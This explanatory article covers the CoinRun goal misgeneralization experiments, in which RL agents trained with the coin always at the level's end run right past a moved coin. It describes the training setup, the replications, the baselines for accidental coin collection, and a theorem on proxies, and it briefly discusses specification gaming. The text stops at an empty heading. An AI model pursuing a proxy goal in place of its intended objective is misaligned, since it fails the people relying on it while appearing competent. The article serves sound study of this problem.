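# CoinRun agents that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

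## The game, the training method and the terms

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that the AI company OpenAI released in 2018 to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The player runs and jumps through a level to collect a single coin. Researchers call a program that plays such a game an agent. People discuss CoinRun in AI safety because of an experiment first published in 2021. In that experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it.

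### Levels, images and buttons

The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms lie between them, and any of these kills the character at once. The agent gets a fixed reward for touching the coin, 10 points in the version that Langosco and colleagues used, and no reward for anything else. Dying carries no penalty except that the agent misses the coin's reward.

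An episode is one attempt at one level. It ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), who introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. The game runs at 15 steps a second for a human player, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments* on PyPI, and at that rate 1,000 steps last a little over a minute.

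CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, meaning that an algorithm builds each one from a number called a seed. The same seed always yields the same level. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. It also varies the kinds of platform, the crates and the backgrounds, but it always puts the coin at the same end of the level.

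At each step the agent sees only a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on its own character. In a long level, it therefore has to make most of its progress before the coin, which gives the reward, comes into view. The agent acts by choosing one of 15 button combinations, which cover running, jumping and diagonal moves. Several of them do nothing in CoinRun because the same 15 are used for a whole family of games.

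### What OpenAI wanted to measure

Reinforcement learning researchers often tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced CoinRun, compares this to testing an ordinary machine-learning model on its training set. A high score could then come from general skill or from overfitting, which means relying on the particulars of the training levels. OpenAI had already tried separating training levels from test levels in the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, but those have a limited number of levels. CoinRun avoids this shortage by generating levels from more than four billion seeds.

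Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply. Every agent played for 256 million steps. The researchers then stopped the learning and measured performance over 10,000 episodes, both on the training levels and on levels the agent had never seen. They ran the experiment five times with new training sets, using both a small three-layer image network and a deeper one. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved for some of the set sizes.

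| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved practically all of them but failed on a third of new levels. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so that agent had played each of its training levels some 25,000 times. With a small network, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and still noticed some at 16,000. With a deeper network, of the type Langosco and colleagues later used, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels had almost closed by 16,000. For agents trained on 500 levels,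 standard remedies such as data augmentation (here, covering random patches of the image with random colours) also narrowed the gap, and adding randomness to the agent's actions narrowed it more.

In all these comparisons, the same generator produced the training and test levels, and it always put the coin at the right-hand end. This didn't undermine OpenAI's test of whether an agent could handle an unfamiliar arrangement of platforms and saws. But an agent that heads for the coin earns the same score on every level as an equally skilled agent that heads for the right-hand end. The 98% result on new levels is therefore good evidence that the agent can run, jump and dodge, but it doesn't show which of the two the agent is heading for.

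OpenAI also made a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which the coins' positions vary. The generator scatters several coins over the platforms of a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so always running right would not work well. The variant is also much harder than the plain game, and agents were still improving after 2 billion training steps. Later researchers used the plain game instead.

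Researchers mostly used CoinRun as part of Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that OpenAI released in December 2019, of which CoinRun was the first. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) explains that a single game probably does not represent all the challenges that agents face. A still image does not show how fast the character is moving, which matters a lot in mid-jump, so the 2018 version of CoinRun painted two small squares in the corner of the image whose shades encoded horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version leaves the squares out, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) says this makes it significantly more difficult.

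In the same paper, the researchers trained agents with the image blanked out to find what score they could get in each game without seeing it. In CoinRun such an agent scored about 5 out of 10. Since the coin is worth 10 and is the only reward, the agent must have reached it in roughly half the levels without seeing it, presumably by some fixed routine of running right and jumping.

### How the agent learns

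The actor, or policy, is the part of the agent that chooses actions. It is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a probability for each of the 15 button combinations. The agent then picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the numbers inside the network so that actions that led to reward become more probable.

The trouble is that in CoinRun the reward comes once, at the end, after perhaps a hundred actions. Most of them were probably fine and some were lucky escapes. To sort them out, many algorithms train a critic, or value function, alongside the actor. The critic looks at the same image and estimates how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises after a jump, the jump was a good one. In its simplest form the score for an action, called its advantage, is

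advantage = reward + γ × (estimate after) − (estimate before)

where γ is a number just below 1. Say the critic's estimate is 6.0 as the character approaches a saw and 7.0 once it has cleared it. With γ at 0.999 the jump scores about +1, although it earned no points itself. Had the character hit the saw, the episode would have ended with nothing further to come, and the action would have scored −6. The critic's estimates thus steer the actor's training from moment to moment. The critic never presses a button.

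The discount rate, γ, makes later reward count for less than earlier reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues set it at 0.999 per step, and Langosco and colleagues kept that setting. A coin worth 10 then counts for about 9.5 if it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 if it is 500 steps away, so an agent gains by reaching it sooner. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's estimate can be read as 10 times the chance of getting the coin, discounted for the delay.

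Both teams trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes PPO as alternating between two phases. First the agent plays with its current policy and stores what happened. Then the algorithm goes over the stored experience several times, adjusting the policy on each pass. Reusing experience reduces the amount of new data needed, but because that experience came from the old policy, adjusting too much based on it can badly damage what the agent already does well.

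PPO's answer is to cap the benefit of any change. For each stored action it computes the ratio *r* of the new probability to the old one, and it maximizes the average of

min( *r* × A, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, ε is usually 0.2, and "clip" means that a ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of the range. Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.30 in front of a certain saw, and the jump turned out well. The algorithm gains by raising that probability to 0.36. Beyond 0.36 the formula yields nothing more, so the push stops until the agent has played again with its new policy. For an action that turned out badly, the push downwards stops at 0.24 in the same way. The cap matters in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average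 of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other restraint.

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic share one image-processing network, and each has its own small network on top. The agents have no memory, so each action depends on a single image.

When training ends, the numbers in the network stop changing, and the critic and the reward no longer influence the agent's actions. The reward was a signal to the training algorithm and was never part of the image, so a trained agent that runs past a coin gets no sign that it missed the coin.

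### Goals, capabilities and rewards

Langosco and colleagues call the reward on which an agent trains the intended objective, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. The behavioral objective is the goal the agent appears to pursue, which observers have to infer from its behavior. As long as the coin lies at the right-hand end, they cannot tell whether that goal is moving right or collecting the coin, because the two look alike. Moving right is a proxy here, meaning that it coincides with the intended objective during training but can diverge from it later.

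The goals of running right and collecting the coin lead to different behavior only under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which an agent trained and those in which it is tested. Putting the coin at a random spot is such a shift. A new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place is not, even if its platforms are unfamiliar, because it comes from the same generator with the same settings.

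After such a shift, an agent can lose its competence, which is called a capability failure. In CoinRun, it might run into a saw or get stuck against a crate, and reach neither the coin nor the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from another game, in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent.

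Goal misgeneralization looks quite different on the screen. The agent clears the chasms, dodges the enemies and arrives at the right-hand wall, with the coin somewhere behind it. In the definition of Langosco and colleagues, the agent gets low reward in the new setting because it goes on acting capably while appearing to pursue some other reward. "Appearing" is meant seriously. The definition is about conduct, and Shah and colleagues state outright that theirs requires no inner representation of a goal and no desire for it. (Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all.)

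Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra training would be enough. Otherwise they count the case as a capability failure. The agent seems to meet this condition easily when the coin is on a platform along its usual route. The case is less clear when the agent would have to double back to the left to reach the coin, because ordinary CoinRun levels give little practice at that.

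Goal misgeneralization is different from a mistake in the reward, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded agents for distance covered to the right, hoping they would pick up the coin on the way. An agent that ran past a moved coin would then get full reward for behaviour nobody wanted, which is the sign of a badly written reward. Langosco and colleagues call this mistake reward misspecification, and Shah and colleagues call the resulting behaviour specification gaming. In the real CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin scores zero, because the reward is correct wherever the coin is placed, as it was throughout training.

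## The original experiment: moving the coin after training

People concerned with AI safety had argued since at least 2016 that a program could learn to pursue something other than what its reward described. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey took part in the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together in small research teams. They knew of no experiment showing that this could happen, so they set out to produce one. Koch and Langosco had each thought of doing a demonstration, and Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun test.

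The team released a preprint that year. On 23 June, Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco presented the results on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). The team first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure." Langosco and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, with David Krueger as an additional author.

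### Training on the ordinary game

The team trained its CoinRun agents on the standard game, where the coin sits beside the right-hand wall, so the ambiguity between collecting the coin and running right was already present in a benchmark that many researchers used. For the paper's other experiments, the team built special training games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Another mouse, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. An agent rewarded for opening chests made detours to collect more keys than it could use.

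Langosco and colleagues list these settings for training:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training levels | 100,000 |
| Difficulty | Procgen's "hard" mode |
| Length of training | 200 million time steps |
| Discount rate (γ) | 0.999 |
| PPO clipping range (ε) | 0.2 |
| Learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the network) | 0.0005 |
| Entropy bonus (a small incentive to keep the actions varied) | 0.01 |
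| Games running at once | 64 on each of 4 workers |
| Steps in each game between updates | 256 |
| Passes over the stored experience | 3 |

A human player, at 15 steps a second, would need about five months of non-stop play to complete 200 million steps. Each training run took about 30 hours on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. That is little enough computing for a small team to repeat the training several times.

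The team needed agents with general skill at running and jumping, and training on 100,000 levels was a good way to get them. An agent that has only memorized a few levels tends to fail when anything changes, and if it then falls into a chasm, we learn little about its goal. If an episode takes about 100 steps, the average in OpenAI's earlier experiments, an agent played each of the 100,000 levels only about 20 times, compared with about 25,000 times for OpenAI's agents with 100 levels.

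The network is based on IMPALA, an image-processing design that Cobbe and colleagues also used for their deeper agents. Langosco and colleagues left out the component that gives the original design a memory. Without a memory or the squares that showed speed in the 2018 game, the agents had no direct measure of their speed, but they still learned to get through the levels competently.

### Moving the coin

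For the test, the team put the trained agents into levels where the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach. Langosco and Pfau modified the Procgen games for this purpose, and the team made the code public. The agents got no further training, and they had never met a level of this kind. Researchers call this a zero-shot test. (The team also trained some agents with a share of randomly placed coins, to find out how much variation would prevent the failure.)

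Langosco and colleagues describe the coin's new position only as random and accessible. Since the coin was accessible, inability to reach it doesn't explain why the agents ran past it. But the paper's description doesn't specify how often the coin lands on the agent's usual route. An agent that is just running right will sometimes hit such a coin by accident, so the team measured accidental collection separately.

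Moving the coin changed very little else in the game, so everything an agent had learned about getting past obstacles remained useful. An agent that had learned to look for the coin would have needed to use the same skills to reach a different place, sometimes with a detour.

### What the agents did

The trained agents competently reached the end of the level when the coin was in its usual place. When the coin was elsewhere, Langosco and colleagues write, the agent "generally ignores the coin completely and proceeds to the end of the level". According to jbkjr and Langosco, it sometimes ran into the coin along the way but often missed it. Jacob Hilton, a co-creator of Procgen, commented under their post that there was no doubt the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level and not to the coin.

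The words "generally" and "often" come from Langosco and colleagues, whose description of this test gives neither a percentage nor the number of test episodes. They do give counts for some other tests, such as 114 episodes in which an agent reached a wall that it could pass through. They show the measured rates for the moved coin only as points on a graph, so anyone who quotes an exact failure rate from the original experiment has probably estimated it by eye.

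In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds. (In a later revision, they write "multiple" instead of "ten".) A training seed, unlike the seed that generates a level, determines the random choices made during training, such as the numbers the network starts with, so two runs with different seeds can produce different agents. Agreement across ten seeds makes it unlikely that the habit of running past the coin was a fluke. The seeds change only the random choices in training, so the agreement doesn't show what would happen with another kind of network or training method. In an early version of the paper, the team also wrote that the experiments demonstrate that failures of this kind exist but do not prove that they will occur in problems of interest.

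The agents passed the coin, but it is a little less certain what they were heading for. In the forum post, jbkjr and Langosco describe the behavioral objective as something like "get to the end of the level". In the paper, Langosco and colleagues describe it as "move right". They also mention a third possibility, that the agent was heading for a tall wall facing left. All three objectives lead the character to the same place, so moving the coin cannot distinguish between them. The team therefore ran other tests with altered walls.

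It is similarly unclear what went wrong when the coin was on screen. The agent may have detected the coin and kept running anyway, or, as Langosco and colleagues suggest in their introduction, it may not have recognized the coin away from its usual position. The behavior looks the same in both cases, and both count as goal misgeneralization.

### One episode from start to finish

Shah and colleagues later trained their own CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and published videos of it in levels where the coin had been moved. It fails in the same way as the original agents. One set of videos is hand-picked and another is randomly selected, so viewers can check that the hand-picked episodes are not outliers.

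Unless the coin is close to the start, the level at first looks like any training level. The agent runs right, dodging monsters and obstacles as it did in training.

The coin comes into view somewhere before the end of the level. If it lies in the character's path, the agent collects it and the episode ends. If it is out of the way, such as on a higher platform, an agent seeking the coin would have to change course. This agent continues towards the end of the level, and the coin passes out of view behind it.

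The original agents had no memory, so a coin could not affect their actions once it had left the image. Even an agent that had learned to pursue coins to some extent could have done so only while the coin was visible.

When the character reaches the end of the level, the game continues, because the coin is elsewhere and touching the wall doesn't end the episode. In training, the character would have touched the coin here and the episode would have stopped at once, so the agent has had almost no practice at being at the end of a level with no coin there. Rohin Shah, who had advised the team, wrote in a comment under jbkjr and Langosco's post that the agent runs to the rightmost end of the level and jumps.

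In the videos, the episode runs out of time and the agent scores zero. An agent that reached the end of the level in 200 of its 1,000 steps would have 800 left, or about 53 seconds at human speed, to go back and look for the coin, so lack of time is a poor explanation for missing it.

### Sorting the outcomes

An agent that falls into the first chasm also scores zero, so the reward alone can't distinguish an agent that has lost its skills from one that uses them to get to the wrong place. The team classed a failure as a capability failure if the character died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end.

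In their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure by altering the contrast of the agent's input images. This corrupted the agent's view of the game, whereas moving the coin left its view of the obstacles intact.

The sorting rule doesn't require anyone to guess what an agent wants, but it misplaces some episodes. An agent that bumps into the coin on its way to the wall counts as a success. One that runs past the coin and then hits a saw has reached neither the coin nor the wall, so its episode doesn't count as goal misgeneralization. Both cases make the measured rate of goal misgeneralization lower than the share of episodes in which the agent ignored the coin. An agent might also try for the coin, misjudge the jump and carry on to the end, which would be wrongly counted as goal misgeneralization. The videos can help with such cases, but the category is based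 only on the outcome.

The team also changed its way of measuring capability failure between 2021 and 2022, while keeping the same definition:

| | Levels used to measure capability failure | Levels used to measure goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, 2021 | Coin at a random place | Coin at a random place |
| Conference paper, 2022 | Training levels, with the coin typically at the end | Coin at a random place |

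In the 2021 version, the rates of capability failure and goal misgeneralization came from the same levels. An episode could end in either failure or with the coin, so the three percentages should add up to 100. In the 2022 paper the two rates come from different levels, so subtracting both from 100 doesn't show how often the agent collected the coin.

The 2022 method measures basic skill more cleanly. When the coin is in an awkward place, an agent may die attempting a difficult jump to get it, although it could have reached the end of the level safely. An agent seldom faces that difficulty when the coin is at the end, so its failures there usually show a lack of basic skill. A reader, adamShimi, noted under jbkjr and Langosco's post that capability failures became more frequent among agents trained with more randomly placed coins. He wondered whether those agents had learned that running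 right was not enough but weren't yet good enough to do anything more complicated.

A low rate of capability failure on training levels does not prove that an agent stays competent when the coin has moved. The episodes that the team counted as goal misgeneralization are better evidence that it does, because an agent still has to get past chasms, saws and enemies to reach the end of an altered level.

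## Replications, and coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up fairly often. To reach the right-hand end, it has to cross the whole level, running or jumping through many of the places where a moved coin might be. An accidental touch earns the same reward as a deliberate one. The number of coins collected therefore doesn't show whether the agent was seeking them unless it is compared with the number the agent would have touched by accident.

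Langosco and colleagues estimated that number with the invisible-coin baseline, the rate at which an agent touches a coin it cannot see. One way to measure it is to leave the coin in the game, with its usual reward, but stop drawing it in the image. The agent then collects coins only by accident. Suppose an agent gets 45 coins in 100 levels when the game draws the coin and 44 when it doesn't. Seeing the coin makes almost no difference, so the agent collected nearly all of the 45 by accident. If the figures are 90 and 44, the agent must be using the sight of the coin to find it.

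Because the same agent plays both versions, its skill at dodging saws and enemies cancels out. Hiding the coin is also a mild change, since the coin was out of view for most of a long training level. In training, the agent regularly saw a coin only near the right-hand wall, and there is also no coin there when the coin is visible but has been moved.

The comparison uses totals, so if an agent swerved towards the coin in some levels and jumped clear of it in others, the two effects could cancel out and go unnoticed.

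### DeepMind's replication

Shah and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind ran this comparison on their own agents, using their own modified version of the game. They also changed the training algorithm and the network. They replaced PPO with V-MPO, which also has an actor and a critic but adjusts the actor by a different rule. They placed a 256-unit LSTM (long short-term memory) after the image-processing layers to carry information from one time step to the next.

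| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory | None | LSTM, 256 units |
| Training levels | 100,000 | 99,999,999 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Place of the moved coin | A random spot the character can reach | A random distance along the level, in steps of 10%, on a solid surface |
| Main measure | Share of episodes that miss the coin and reach the end | Average reward out of 10 |

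The DeepMind team trained agents with ten random seeds, for up to 500,000 updates each. From each run, it kept the version of the network with the highest average reward and evaluated it on 1,000 episodes. This selection could not have favoured agents that ignore the coin, because ignoring it brings no extra reward when the coin is at the end of the level and reduces reward when the coin is anywhere else.

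Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level scored poorly when it was in the middle, because they typically ran on to the end. They earned "nearly identical" rewards when the researchers made the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that the agents collected coins only by hitting them at random on the way to the end.

So the failure doesn't depend on PPO or on a lack of memory. It had been reasonable to suspect a lack of memory, since an agent with memory could in principle reach the wall, find no coin there and go back for one it had passed. The DeepMind agents had memory and still ran out of time. They also trained on about a thousand times as many levels as the original agents, but this didn't help, and the coin was in the same place in all of those levels.

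Both teams used actor-critic training and the same general kind of image-processing network, so the replication is not evidence about very different designs. In the replication's control, agents trained with the same algorithm and network but with varied coin positions did go for the coin, so the setup could produce a coin-seeking agent.

How the researchers placed the coin affects how many coins an agent hits by accident. Shah and colleagues picked a distance along the level, in steps of 10%, and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid, so it rests on a surface where the character may well be walking. The possible distances include the far end, where the coin usually is. If the range starts at the very beginning of the level, there are 11 possible distances, and an agent that only runs right will find the coin in its usual place in about one test level in 11.

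### A script that only goes right

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training with the original numbers of levels and steps to get an ordinary agent. They wanted to compare it with one they had corrected using a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with the coin in a random place.

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much of that result was accidental, since on its own it looks like moderate success at collecting coins. They ran a simple script instead of making the coin invisible. The script switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It doesn't look at the image and has learned nothing, yet it got the coin 55.50% of the time.

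The trained agent was therefore ahead by 3.63 percentage points. The script left 44.50% of the coins uncollected, so that is how much room there was for improvement. The share of this room that the trained agent used is

(59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50) = 3.63 / 44.50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. An agent that went for every coin and never died would have used all of it. After 200 million steps of training, 8% is very little.

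Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Over 50,000 levels, luck in which levels come up typically shifts a rate like 59% by about 0.2 percentage points. If the script also played 50,000 levels, luck would typically shift the difference between the two rates by about 0.3 points, and the actual gap is more than 11 times that. But Armstrong and colleagues don't state how many levels the script played. If it played only 1,000, the typical shift would be about 1.6 points and the gap a little over twice that, so chance would be an unlikely but possible explanation. They also give a single rate for the trained agent, with no spread across training seeds, so it isn't clear how much another training run's rate would differ from 59.13%.

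Better survival is a more likely cause. The script blunders into enemies and chasms, and once it has died it can't touch anything. Armstrong and colleagues call it plausible that the trained agent's lead comes from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck. The arithmetic shows how little extra survival would be enough. Suppose that both players touch 65% of the coins they get as far as. To reach its score, the script would have to get as far as the coin in about 85% of levels, and the trained agent in about 91%. A difference of six points in survival would then produce the whole gap without the trained agent paying any attention to the coin. (The 65% is invented for the example.)

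The script is a less precise baseline than the trained agent with an invisible coin. The script can't see the coin, but it also jumps at different moments from the trained agent, so it passes through different parts of the level. If the trained agent happened to jump over more coins than the script did, the 3.63 points would understate any attraction to the coin. The two totals don't show whether this happened.

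Armstrong and colleagues therefore also looked at what the agent did. In one level it ran past the coin to the right-hand wall and stayed there, jumping up and down, with the coin still visible in the image behind it. This is stronger evidence than the percentages, because the agent had time to fetch the coin and needed no memory to know it was there.

In another level, the trained agent stayed on the left, short of a group of monsters, and reached neither the coin nor the end. This is a capability failure under the original team's sorting rule. The agent got no coin in 40.87% of levels, but that figure includes capability failures like this one, so the rate of goal misgeneralization is lower.

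### A rerun in which the agent could ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and McGill University reproduced the failure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained an agent with PPO on the ordinary game and tested it on 1,000 seeds of the moved-coin version that the original team had published. They describe the agent as consistently reaching the coin in training and completely ignoring it in the test, but they show its score only as a line on a graph.

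They wanted to know whether an agent in an unfamiliar situation could avoid the failure by handing over to a supervisor, a second agent they had trained on levels with moved coins. Their first method was to have the first agent hand over whenever its actor was unusually uncertain. One measure of uncertainty was the probability the actor gave to its most likely action. They recorded these probabilities on ordinary levels and set a cut-off, such as the value below which the lowest 20% fell. In the test, the agent handed over whenever the probability dropped below the cut-off. They also tried four other measures of uncertainty, including how evenly the probabilities were spread over the 15 button combinations.

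With all five, the agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of a level. Only the coin's absence from the wall seems to have prompted the requests. Trinh and colleagues had expected the misplaced coin to prompt them, since the coin's position was what had actually changed.

This fits DeepMind's result, but it is weaker evidence. An agent that had learned to collect coins might also have been confident in its actions when it saw one, and so not have asked for help. Hiding the coin tests whether seeing it changes where the agent goes, while the requests for help show only where the actor's choices became less certain.

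In their rerun, Trinh and colleagues found that a sizable share of the moved coins were on ledges, and they show the agent jumping straight over one of them. The character often has to jump at a ledge anyway, so whether it touches the coin can depend on the height and timing of that jump. Small differences in jumping style could therefore change the number of coins collected by accident, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing Armstrong and colleagues' agent with their script.

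The supervisor is also relevant to the 8% figure. Although it had trained on moved coins, a combination of the two agents, trained on the test levels to choose between them, scored clearly higher. A real agent may not be able to collect 100% of the coins. If the practical limit were 90%, the trained agent of Armstrong and colleagues would have gained 3.63 of a possible 34.50 points, or about 11%, which is still a small share.

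### Why the baselines disagree

The replications agree that the agent mostly ignores the coin, but they leave some doubt about whether the coin influences it slightly. Shah and colleagues found almost no influence. But Langosco and colleagues report that even agents trained with the coin always at the end had a goal misgeneralization rate below the baseline. On the face of it, their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it, so they must have been slightly sensitive to it.

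That reading depends on what the baseline counts. Langosco and colleagues describe it once as the rate at which an agent would capture an invisible coin, and elsewhere as the base rate for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy. For the comparison to make sense, it must measure how often such a policy misses the coin, because the rate of goal misgeneralization counts episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. Their description leaves unclear how they count episodes in which the agent misses the coin and then dies.

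Those episodes could create the gap by themselves. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin plays 100 levels, touching the coin by accident in 40 and missing it in 60. Of those 60, it reaches the end in 50 and dies or gets stuck in 10, so its rate of goal misgeneralization is 50%. If the baseline counts every missed coin, it is 60%, and the agent appears to be ten percentage points better than one that ignores the coin, even though it ignores the coin too. If the baseline leaves out the 10 unfinished levels, it is 50% and the gap disappears.

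Shah and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this difficulty by measuring average reward both with the coin visible and with it invisible. An agent that dies before touching the coin scores zero in both cases, so deaths can't make the two results differ unless seeing the coin changes how often the agent dies. DeepMind's result is therefore the better guide to how much the coin matters.

Armstrong and colleagues remark in a footnote that their agent's score is quite different from the one in the original team's graph. One of the original authors confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines, and said that the later group's scoring method was reasonable. They don't explain in the footnote how the baselines differed. Until someone does, it makes little sense to compare the 59.13% with the points on the original graph.

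Both teams may also be right about their own agents. In training, a coin was in view during the last few moves of every successful episode. A PPO agent without a memory might have learned to link some of those moves to the coin, while a V-MPO agent trained on far more levels did not. Coin placement could matter too. If most coins lie directly in the agent's path, the agent will hit them whether or not it sees them, and a slight attraction will be hard to detect.

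A "nearly identical" result could still include a small pull toward the coin. Over 1,000 episodes, a coin rate near one half typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance. Averaging ten agents with 1,000 episodes each would reduce that to about half a point. Such a test could easily miss an effect of one point, but an agent that was really looking for the coin should have shown a difference of at least 20 points, which the test would have detected.

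Some later researchers score agents on the proxy as well as on the intended objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in other games, including a version of the keys-and-chests game. The researchers first check that an agent plays well in levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behavior. Then they measure how well it does by the proxy in levels where the two call for different behavior. They never use the proxy as a training reward. In the keys-and-chests game, they found it hard to define the proxy exactly, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. At most three chests were within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them.

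The proxy is easier to score in CoinRun. A test could record how often the agent reaches the right-hand end in ordinary levels and in levels with a moved coin, and how often it touches the coin when the coin is visible and when it isn't. This would give separate counts for deaths, coins collected by accident and coins collected deliberately.

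## Why training produced an agent that runs right

In training, an agent that looked for the coin would have scored no better than the agents that later ran past it, so the reward can't explain why the agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The cause must be something in the network and the training algorithm, but for CoinRun, proposals about what it was are still mostly conjecture.

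### Both goals earn the same reward

Suppose that the character touches the coin at step 150 of a training level. With a discount rate of 0.999, the coin is then worth

10 × 0.999^150 ≈ 8.6

points, counted from the start of the level. Now imagine that OpenAI had kept the coin only as decoration and had paid the 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, meaning the spot where the coin sits. The character gets there at step 150 as well, so it earns the same 8.6 points. If it dawdles and arrives at step 300, it earns about 7.4 under either rule, and if it dies on the way it earns nothing.

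PPO uses only the images, actions and rewards, which would all be identical under the two rules. The advantages would therefore be identical, and so would every adjustment to the network. With the same training seed, the two rules would in principle produce agents with identical weights.

More levels of this kind don't help. Someone trying to work out from the scores alone which rule OpenAI had used would learn nothing, because each level's score is equally likely under both rules. The odds would be the same after 100,000 levels as at the start. DeepMind's agents trained on almost 100 million levels, and the extra levels didn't help them either.

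*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* puts the argument in general form. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. The researchers then prove a theorem about training sets in which a share α of the levels does separate the goals. They scale scores from 0 to 1 and suppose that training finds some policy within ε of the best possible average score. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in the new levels and falls short of the best score there by more than

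β × C

where β is the share of new levels that separate the goals and C is a loss that pursuing the proxy can exceed in each of them. If 90% of the new levels separate the goals and C is 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45.

In ordinary CoinRun α is zero, so the condition holds even when ε is zero. Better training can't rule out the failure, because an agent with a perfect score can still have it. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists. The researchers state that they did not model inductive bias, which would determine whether training produces one.

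The agent's training never distinguished collecting the coin from running right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the team's paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) accept that blaming the agent for missing this distinction may seem unreasonable, but argue that the ambiguity is exactly what makes the problem hard. They expect more realistic environments to contain proxies that reliably accompany reward in training but may stop doing so later.

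"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Many rewards fit the same behavior in a fixed environment, and watching the agent in other environments can rule some of them out. Similarly, training on CoinRun levels with the coin in other places could narrow the range of goals the agent might learn.

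### Two conditions that are not enough

Koch and colleagues think two conditions are necessary for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must roughly track the reward in training but diverge from it in the test.

CoinRun meets both conditions, which make the failure possible but don't guarantee it. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have trained on the same varied levels, with the same proxy available, and would have passed the test. Koch and colleagues call the conditions very weak, because almost every real-world problem needs varied training and proxies are common in complex environments. They think the outcome depends mostly on the inductive bias of the network and its training algorithm.

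Training on CoinRun seems to be strongly biased toward producing agents that run right. If each training seed had an even chance of producing a coin-seeker, the chance that all ten of the original team's seeds would produce agents that run right would be about 1 in 1,000. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary CoinRun, and it too ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. These results don't explain where the bias comes from.

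### Is running right simpler?

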